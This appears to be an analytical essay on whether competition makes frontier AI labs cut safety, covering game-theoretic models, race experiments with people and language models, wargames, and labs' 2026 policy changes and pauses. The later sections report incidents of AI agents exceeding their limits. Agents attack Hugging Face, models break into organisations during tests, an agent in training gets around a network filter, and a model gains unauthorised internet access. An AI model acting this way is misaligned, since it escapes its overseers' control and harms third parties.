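Competing laboratories have two reasons to develop AI too fast. Each may win a prize by finishing first, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effects of these two incentives. In its model, three laboratories go through a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to build up knowledge, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

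Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under a common rule for all three laboratories, the required reduction is 0.25%, which offsets the loss from receiving the rewards a month later. A laboratory deciding on its own counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75%. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 percentage points. A racing laboratory therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by about 8.3%, 33 times as much as under a common rule.

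| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

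The answer to Gan's question depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between a race and a common rule. Removing it when laboratories already count all the hazard they add closes only 39% of the gap, and the average of the two figures is 65%. The two causes strengthen each other, because a laboratory that ignores most of the hazard it adds will take more risks for the same prize.

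In this model, a safety requirement lowers the risk less than a limit on speed does. Requiring every laboratory to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, and the laboratories respond by racing harder. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed, will slow the laboratories down.

One laboratory's restraint also does less to slow its rivals than the Chicago model suggests. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model of three equally advanced laboratories, when one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what a surviving laboratory would have without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up.

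If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each laboratory's progress would move the whole industry closer to the danger. Gan finds that laboratories would then slow to the pace the common rule would set. In practice, open-source releases come late and leave much out. The model also ignores foreign rivals who could use the published findings.

The percentages are less exact than they look. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The prize's share is whatever part of the gap the other causes don't explain. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead, that share would average 44%. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff, which helps explain why its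 laboratories would accept almost six years of very little research.

### Which assumptions make competition dangerous

The difference in payoff between finishing first and second matters in nearly all of these models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving enmity doubles the safety the leader can maintain. In Gan's model, making the prize depend half as much on arrival dates cuts the risk from 75% to 49%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain themselves partly because the race has no finish line, so a firm that falls behind still earns something and can catch up. Whether AGI would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage therefore matters to the economic argument as well as the military one.

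The effect of competition on safety spending also depends on who suffers when a system fails. If an AI product leaks a bank's records, the bank can switch to a competitor, and the developer loses money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It also finds signs, such as reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, that firms neglect catastrophic risks. A catastrophe would hurt a developer's rivals as much as the developer, so spending more to prevent one gives the developer no advantage over them. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable while the risk of losing control of AI grows.

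The models differ on whether developers should see each other's progress. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once, and knowing that the race is close pushes them to lower it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can respond to what they see, which deters cheating. The second model is the better guide for developers that compete for years and could slow down together. The first may fit the final weeks of a close race, when a firm that learns it is slightly behind has no time to negotiate. But *Racing to the Precipice* also notes that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

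More competitors usually make a race more dangerous, but strong teams that know only their own capabilities are not the only exception. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, especially if they use similar technology. Firms may also wait too long, to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves. Waiting makes sense if a firm could survive the rival's failure and learn from it, but not in Tan's race, where the rival's first failure could ruin everyone.

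More resources raise safety if developers spend enough of them on it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect of cheaper computing power depends on whether additional computing power improves performance or safety faster. Subsidising the most safety-conscious developer may also be better than subsidising any of its competitors, depending on how the developers' individual risks combine, but a government would first have to identify that developer.

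## How people and AI models behave in experimental races

The models of safety spending show what a developer stands to gain by cutting precautions. Researchers have run very few experiments to test whether people in a race actually cut them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of people to race each other in a game based on the earlier model of developers who copy whoever is doing well.

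### How the race worked

Each participant played a company in a "technological race" against one other participant. The instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average and players could not plan for the final round.

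Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and in a tie each player got 50. In each round, players also got 1 point each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6.

At the end of the race, the winner, or either player in a tie, might suffer a "setback" that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a 60% maximum, someone who won after choosing unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser of the race kept the small payments and faced no risk of a setback.

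Players who never changed their choice could expect these earnings, in points:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe player facing a safe one | Safe player facing an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum chance of a setback is 10%, unsafe development is better whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, these payoffs form a stag hunt, so each player does best to match the other. But players could switch between safe and unsafe development from round to round. A single unsafe move beats someone who never makes one, and in a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, it carries only a 10% chance of a setback.

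### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 of them finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, whose average age was 28. Before collecting data, the researchers *preregistered* (publicly recorded) two predictions. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how often that person chose unsafe development.

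Both predictions were wrong. People chose unsafe development about as often at 60% (55.8% of the time) as at 90% (56.4%), and those who had picked riskier gambles were no more likely than others to choose it.

The researchers then added the 10% version, in which people chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time. This difference is barely statistically significant, and the groups also differed in timing and nationality. The 10% sessions began months after the first ones, and 69% of the people in them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The difference is no longer statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality and who played whom.

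People therefore responded surprisingly little to a large change in the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model to interpret their results. When its players are under strong pressure to copy successful players, nearly all of them choose unsafe development if the danger is 10% or 60%, and almost none do if it is 90%. The model comes close to what people did only if its players behave mostly at random.

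After the results refuted their predictions, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to copy their opponents. In one of the simpler regressions, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose the safe or unsafe option, that raises the probability of an unsafe choice from 50% to about 70%. People who made an unsafe choice in the first round also tended to make unsafe choices later.

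The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, the finding in the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant at the 5% level in one version of the analysis, and not significant in the version that leaves out first-round choices. When a player had just chosen unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to do so again. The effect of being ahead is also hard to separate from players' own preferences, because unsafe moves are what put a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who like unsafe moves.

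Patterns found in this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who searches a large set of data will probably find some pattern by chance. If researchers try twenty unrelated comparisons and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The copying result is less likely to be an accident than the one about falling behind, since it is strong in all the main regressions and people often copy their opponents in other repeated games. But both results narrowly miss the 5% significance threshold in the type of analysis that the researchers had preregistered. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that neither result establishes a cause, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before. A new experiment in which researchers predicted both patterns in advance would be a much better test.

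### The same race with AI models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The paper's subtitle calls them frontier models, but five of the seven are small, fast versions that developers sell cheaply.

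Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time. The rate was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models. People chose it 56% of the time, not counting the first round. Pham and colleagues also give the rate at each level of risk over whole races for five of the models.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
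|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The paper uses the phrase "extreme policies" only in its title. It seems to mean that most of the models play much the same way in each race, often choosing the safe option almost every time or the unsafe one almost every time, while people vary a great deal. The researchers used software to group similar openings, which produced eleven patterns. Human players appeared in all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half its races fitted no pattern.

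Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the comparison is between 340 different people and sixty runs of a single model. One person who played sixty times might also behave fairly uniformly.

Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Judging by the game's payoffs, this extreme policy is sensible, since two identical players can do no better. The labels "safe" and "unsafe" are therefore a poor guide to whether a model is cautious in general, and Pham and colleagues warn against reading them that way.

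A model can match the human average and still play quite differently. GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate was within two percentage points of the human rate. But when the researchers trained a program to predict each player's next choice, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Such a model would probably give misleading forecasts of how human rivals would respond to each other.

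It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22.2% of the time, and expected earnings 16.7% of the time. A larger model such as Claude Opus 5 might do far better.

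In a separate test of the AI models, the prompt described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A laboratory that let an AI model make its safety decisions might therefore get opposite decisions from the same model after changing one sentence of its instructions. In people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no correlation with unsafe play.

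Races with three to five players used only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. Most of the formal models suggest that risk rises with more competitors, but these races are not a fair test of that because adding players also changed the payments in each round and made the prompt longer.

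The larger races do help explain why position is so hard to interpret. When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading and 33% when in last place, as the theory about falling behind would predict. When the prompt described the executive as a risk-taker, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63%) than when in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because players who often make unsafe moves tend to take the lead, and the human data could contain the same distortion.

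### A setback that hurts only the winner

In both studies, a setback wipes out everything the winner has earned but doesn't affect the loser, so a player can avoid that risk by losing. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the opponent always chooses unsafe. A player who matches every move ties the race and earns 6.8 points on average. A player who chooses safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind, escapes the setback, and earns 16.6.

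In a race to superintelligence, the loser isn't protected in this way, because the winner's failure could kill everyone. If the winner's setback in the experiment also wiped out the loser's earnings, the player half a step behind would expect to earn 1.7 points instead of 16.6.

That change might make people more careful, since they would be endangering somebody else as well as themselves. Or they might see less reason for restraint, since it would no longer protect them from a reckless opponent. Tan's model predicts the second response from players who are certain that their rival will go ahead. An experiment with shared harm would be easy to run and much more directly relevant to the fear of an AI catastrophe.

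The stakes were also tiny. Participants received £2 plus a bonus of at most £5. An unsafe move earned about three pence more in that round than a safe one. Some participants may have chosen carelessly or out of curiosity. Larger prizes might make people more cautious about losing them, or more determined to win.

Each participant also decided alone, with two minutes to do so. A company has a board, investors and safety staff who can argue with one another, and it can talk to its rivals or ask a government for rules. Participants could do none of this, so the experiment does not test the remedies that opponents of racing usually propose.

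### Officials and experts around a table

Tabletop exercises let players talk, bargain and change the subject. *Intelligence Rising* began in 2018 as a free-form exercise. Four or more teams play governments and companies, such as China, the United States, Google and Baidu, all trying to build transformative AI. Its three lead facilitators answered structured questions from an independent interviewer to draw lessons from the games they had run between September 2020 and July 2024.

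Those lessons are the judgements of people who ran the game, not counts of what players decided. One of the game's stated aims is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. It also puts players in a race from the start, so it can't show how likely a race is, though it may be a good way to explore how one could unfold.

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that advises the US government, runs a more tightly scripted series of games called Day After AGI. The players act as the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a sudden crisis. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads them in discussing options that their imaginary staffs have prepared.

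Rich Girven of RAND reports that policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played nine scenarios in 52 runs over one year. Each run took two hours, and the total was more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about thirteen people per run. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the organisation has now run hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to an AI race. Players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. A leading American company then claims it has reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

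Players often wanted to invest more and relax energy regulations, and they saw ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how far to go. Players who worried more about China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or holding China back. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

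Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting lead favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its usual procedures. Predd and colleagues found that this belief also affected how seriously players considered options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. The same belief matters a great deal in the formal models.

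The script limits what these discussions can show about a real race. It presents a Chinese crash programme as a fact, although the public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence is thin. All the players advise the American president, so nobody plays China, and a group that recommends restraint never learns whether China would have shown restraint too. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) also reports on four runs that began with a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, which naturally turns players' attention to control rather than speed.

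The players are more relevant than paid volunteers on the internet. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another scenario in the series, which drew 119 officials, analysts and experts over ten runs. But the players know that the crisis is imaginary, and they don't have to defend their advice to voters or to a president who disagrees.

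All six runs also used the same script, so there is no comparison group. The organisers could tell half the groups that China had started a crash programme and the other half that it had offered inspections, keeping everything else the same. If the groups told about inspections still recommended speeding up, that would be better evidence of an urge to race than any result from the present script.

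## What AI developers have done under competition

AI developers have billions at stake and have competed for years, so their conduct should be better evidence of how competition affects safety investment than experimental races in which volunteers had a few pounds at stake. The evidence so far is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central promise to pause dangerous work, citing its competitors' likely behaviour as a reason. Later that year OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back training or releases.

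### What one would have to measure

Four figures would help show how competition affects a developer's safety work: the share of its staff who work on safety, the share of its computing power those staff use, the time it spends testing a model before release, and the delay it accepts when tests go badly. Any of them can mislead. If a laboratory grows from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 and its safety team grows from 100 to 150, it does 50% more safety work, yet the safety share of its staff falls from 10% to 7.5%. Testing time can fall because a company is hurrying or because it has automated its tests. Some work is also hard to classify, such as training a model to follow instructions, which makes it both safer and easier to sell.

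None of the leading developers appears to publish an audited figure for any of the four. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which is too vague to compare with anything. In Gan's model, laboratories spend 5% of their computing power on safety, but that figure is an assumption. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's claim that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on safety, because a company could double its speed while tripling its safety budget.

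Most of the few figures that trace back to a developer come from Anthropic, and they describe changes rather than levels. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Calculating the share of staff doing such work would require knowing how many already did it. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that AI tools were uncovering flaws on this scale across the industry, so the number may reflect better searching as much as greater effort.

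Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The delay sets Anthropic back by less than its full length because the company's smaller research projects continue. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges these projects will make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

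These figures have no 2025 equivalents, so they can't show whether safety investment rose or fell as competition grew. The remaining evidence is what developers have promised and what they have visibly done.

### A promise to pause that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), restated the company's "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Neither sentence makes the pause depend on competitors,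 though earlier versions left Anthropic some room to respond to a reckless rival.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

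An appendix sets out what Anthropic still promises in relation to competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
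| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind or ahead, the case that most worries opponents of racing, or when Anthropic cannot judge a rival's safety. If Anthropic had four competitors and an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all four only 24% of the time.

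Whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound depends on how many serious competitors there are. In the simple example of firms dividing resources between speed and safety, a firm that leaves a race of five barely lowers the risk of disaster. If one of two firms leaves, the other has no competitor, and the risk falls from 20% to zero. In the September 2026 commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says he thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, a pause by either company could reduce the risk much more than Anthropic's argument suggests, provided the other did not keep racing against China.

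One critic in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called Anthropic's move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and pointed out that the company could have written a conditional one from the start. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong.

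Anthropic had reasons besides competition for rewriting its policy. It writes that its old lists of required controls had proved "overly rigid", and that it could not say in advance which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. The new policy weakens Anthropic's obligation to stop because of its models' risks, but it adds duties that make those risks easier to see. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks every three to six months, and it plans to have outside experts review such reports. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the rewrite as the policy's most significant update yet.

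By July Anthropic had also changed its definition of a "highly capable" model. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that probably results from automated research. The promises to delay therefore apply only to very advanced systems, but a company close to building such a system has the most to gain by hurrying.

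OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a clause with a similar effect. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has really changed and then announce the adjustment publicly. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released such a system. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI intended to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the clause may not last.

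### The pauses of 2026

The evidence on the other side consists of developers holding back their own work. Six cases became public between August and November:

| What the developer did | When it became public | Cause | Length | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release | 18 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | About two weeks | After |
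| Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments | 31 August | Concern about alignment and security, after its models broke into three organisations | Several weeks | After |
| Meta delayed a Muse model | 15 September | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Before release |
| OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 25 September | An internal model gained unauthorised internet access | No end date set in advance | After the breach |
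| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | October release cancelled | Before release |
| Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model | 30 November | A higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks | Before |

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes the August pause and says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In mid-September, The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* still reported that run as on hold, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to follow these pauses. Anthropic announced its own halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing the break-ins that had happened during badly configured tests.

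Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ. According to the Press Trust of India, it followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

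Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra's developer had shelved it. This may be the best example of a developer acting on a failed test before the public could use the model. The developer may not have lost much time, however, because GPT-6.2 Astra was among the newest models by November. Meta's delay is the weakest example. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together.

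Anthropic's November delay of its next model release has drawn the closest scrutiny. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

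The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* raises several objections. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where it warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors. It also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

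The same October post mentions an earlier and apparently larger sacrifice. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic dropped its promise to pause that same February, so a company can evidently weaken its written commitments and still hold back a particular model.

The pauses are evidence against Tan's model, in which a player who is certain that the rival will deploy never waits. But they are consistent with at least two other models. The summer's incidents may have raised developers' estimates of the danger enough for a firm to slow down alone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Or a company a few months ahead may have spent a few weeks of its lead on safety, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If so, the pause is weak evidence of how the company would behave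 with a lead of three days.

It is also unclear how rivals respond to a pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. It may have sped up because competitors were distracted, or it may have been following a schedule set months earlier.

### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a "global coordination mechanism" for a joint slowdown, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at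 least one rival would always refuse.

By September, people inside the laboratories were making similar appeals. According to Axios, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The campaign took its name from *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of leading AI companies.

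Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of 12 September, where he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

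He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's. They check that the company keeps its promises and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators matter to the other two steps because rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if they can't verify it. Antitrust law is another obstacle to agreements between companies. It restricts deals among competitors, and a joint promise to slow their products could look like a cartel. Amodei therefore wanted government support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin, according to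 The Indian Express. He promised to accept evaluators on the same terms.

Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support, but this committed them to little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk endorsed no specific policy, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores told his followers that tech companies have a long history of paying lobbyists to oppose what they advocate in public. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, Axios reported.

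In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that when Anthropic called for a slower race, it was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader benefits from any rule that freezes everyone's position. That makes Amodei's motives hard to judge, but it doesn't make his argument wrong. A company that was losing would also have had a selfish reason to ask for a slower race.

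Governments were less receptive. President Trump said on 14 September that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, and Vice President JD Vance called companies' requests for government regulation a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams (2026). In China, the Global Times saw the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as Alberto recounts.

### The White House Accord and the November proposals

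Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the matter, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

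Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for binding rules. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and regulators could stop training or release if the danger was too great. To limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work.

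If a developer produced a frontier model every four months and could not work on the next one during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because the developer could continue its research with older models. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work during the 14 days.

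OpenAI published its own essay a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before systems pass each threshold.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, replied to Amodei that the largest laboratories could write the rules aimed at them and use those rules to shut others out. He also asked who would watch the officials in charge. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed legislation but objects to Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei hopes that a successful and careful company will pull its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz answers that such a company also pulls them towards superintelligence. He believes its best practices are still inadequate, so its rivals would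 speed up while adopting safeguards that aren't good enough.

By early December 2026 the companies had carried out only some of this:

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators inside companies | Anthropic has begun working with them; OpenAI promised in September to do the same |
| Common standards and a speed limit for American developers | Still proposals, with no federal law behind them |
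| A wait before new models help build their successors | Anthropic alone, for 14 days |
| White House Accord | Six companies have signed; compliance is voluntary |
| Cooperation with China | An incident hotline and an agreement to talk |

The companies have thus done the most on the measures that least hurt their competitive position. Evaluations slow a company down only if someone acts on the findings. A binding limit on the pace of AI development would slow every company, but no company can impose one on its rivals.

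### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of competition

It is hard to tell whether competition lowers safety investment because the leading AI companies all compete with each other, leaving no similar frontier developers without rivals to compare them with. They also all learned of the attack on Hugging Face in the same month. Before-and-after comparisons have the same problem. Anthropic loosened its policy in February and postponed training in November, but competition was fierce on both dates. Evidence of danger had grown in between, which suggests that incidents can change a company's behaviour even if the race doesn't ease. This comparison doesn't show how much more careful Anthropic would have been without rivals.

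Almost all public information about these decisions also comes from the companies. They have good reason to announce a pause and none to announce that they cut a test short, so the public record will tend to make them look more cautious than they are. Evaluators embedded in the companies could correct this if their contracts let them publish what they see.

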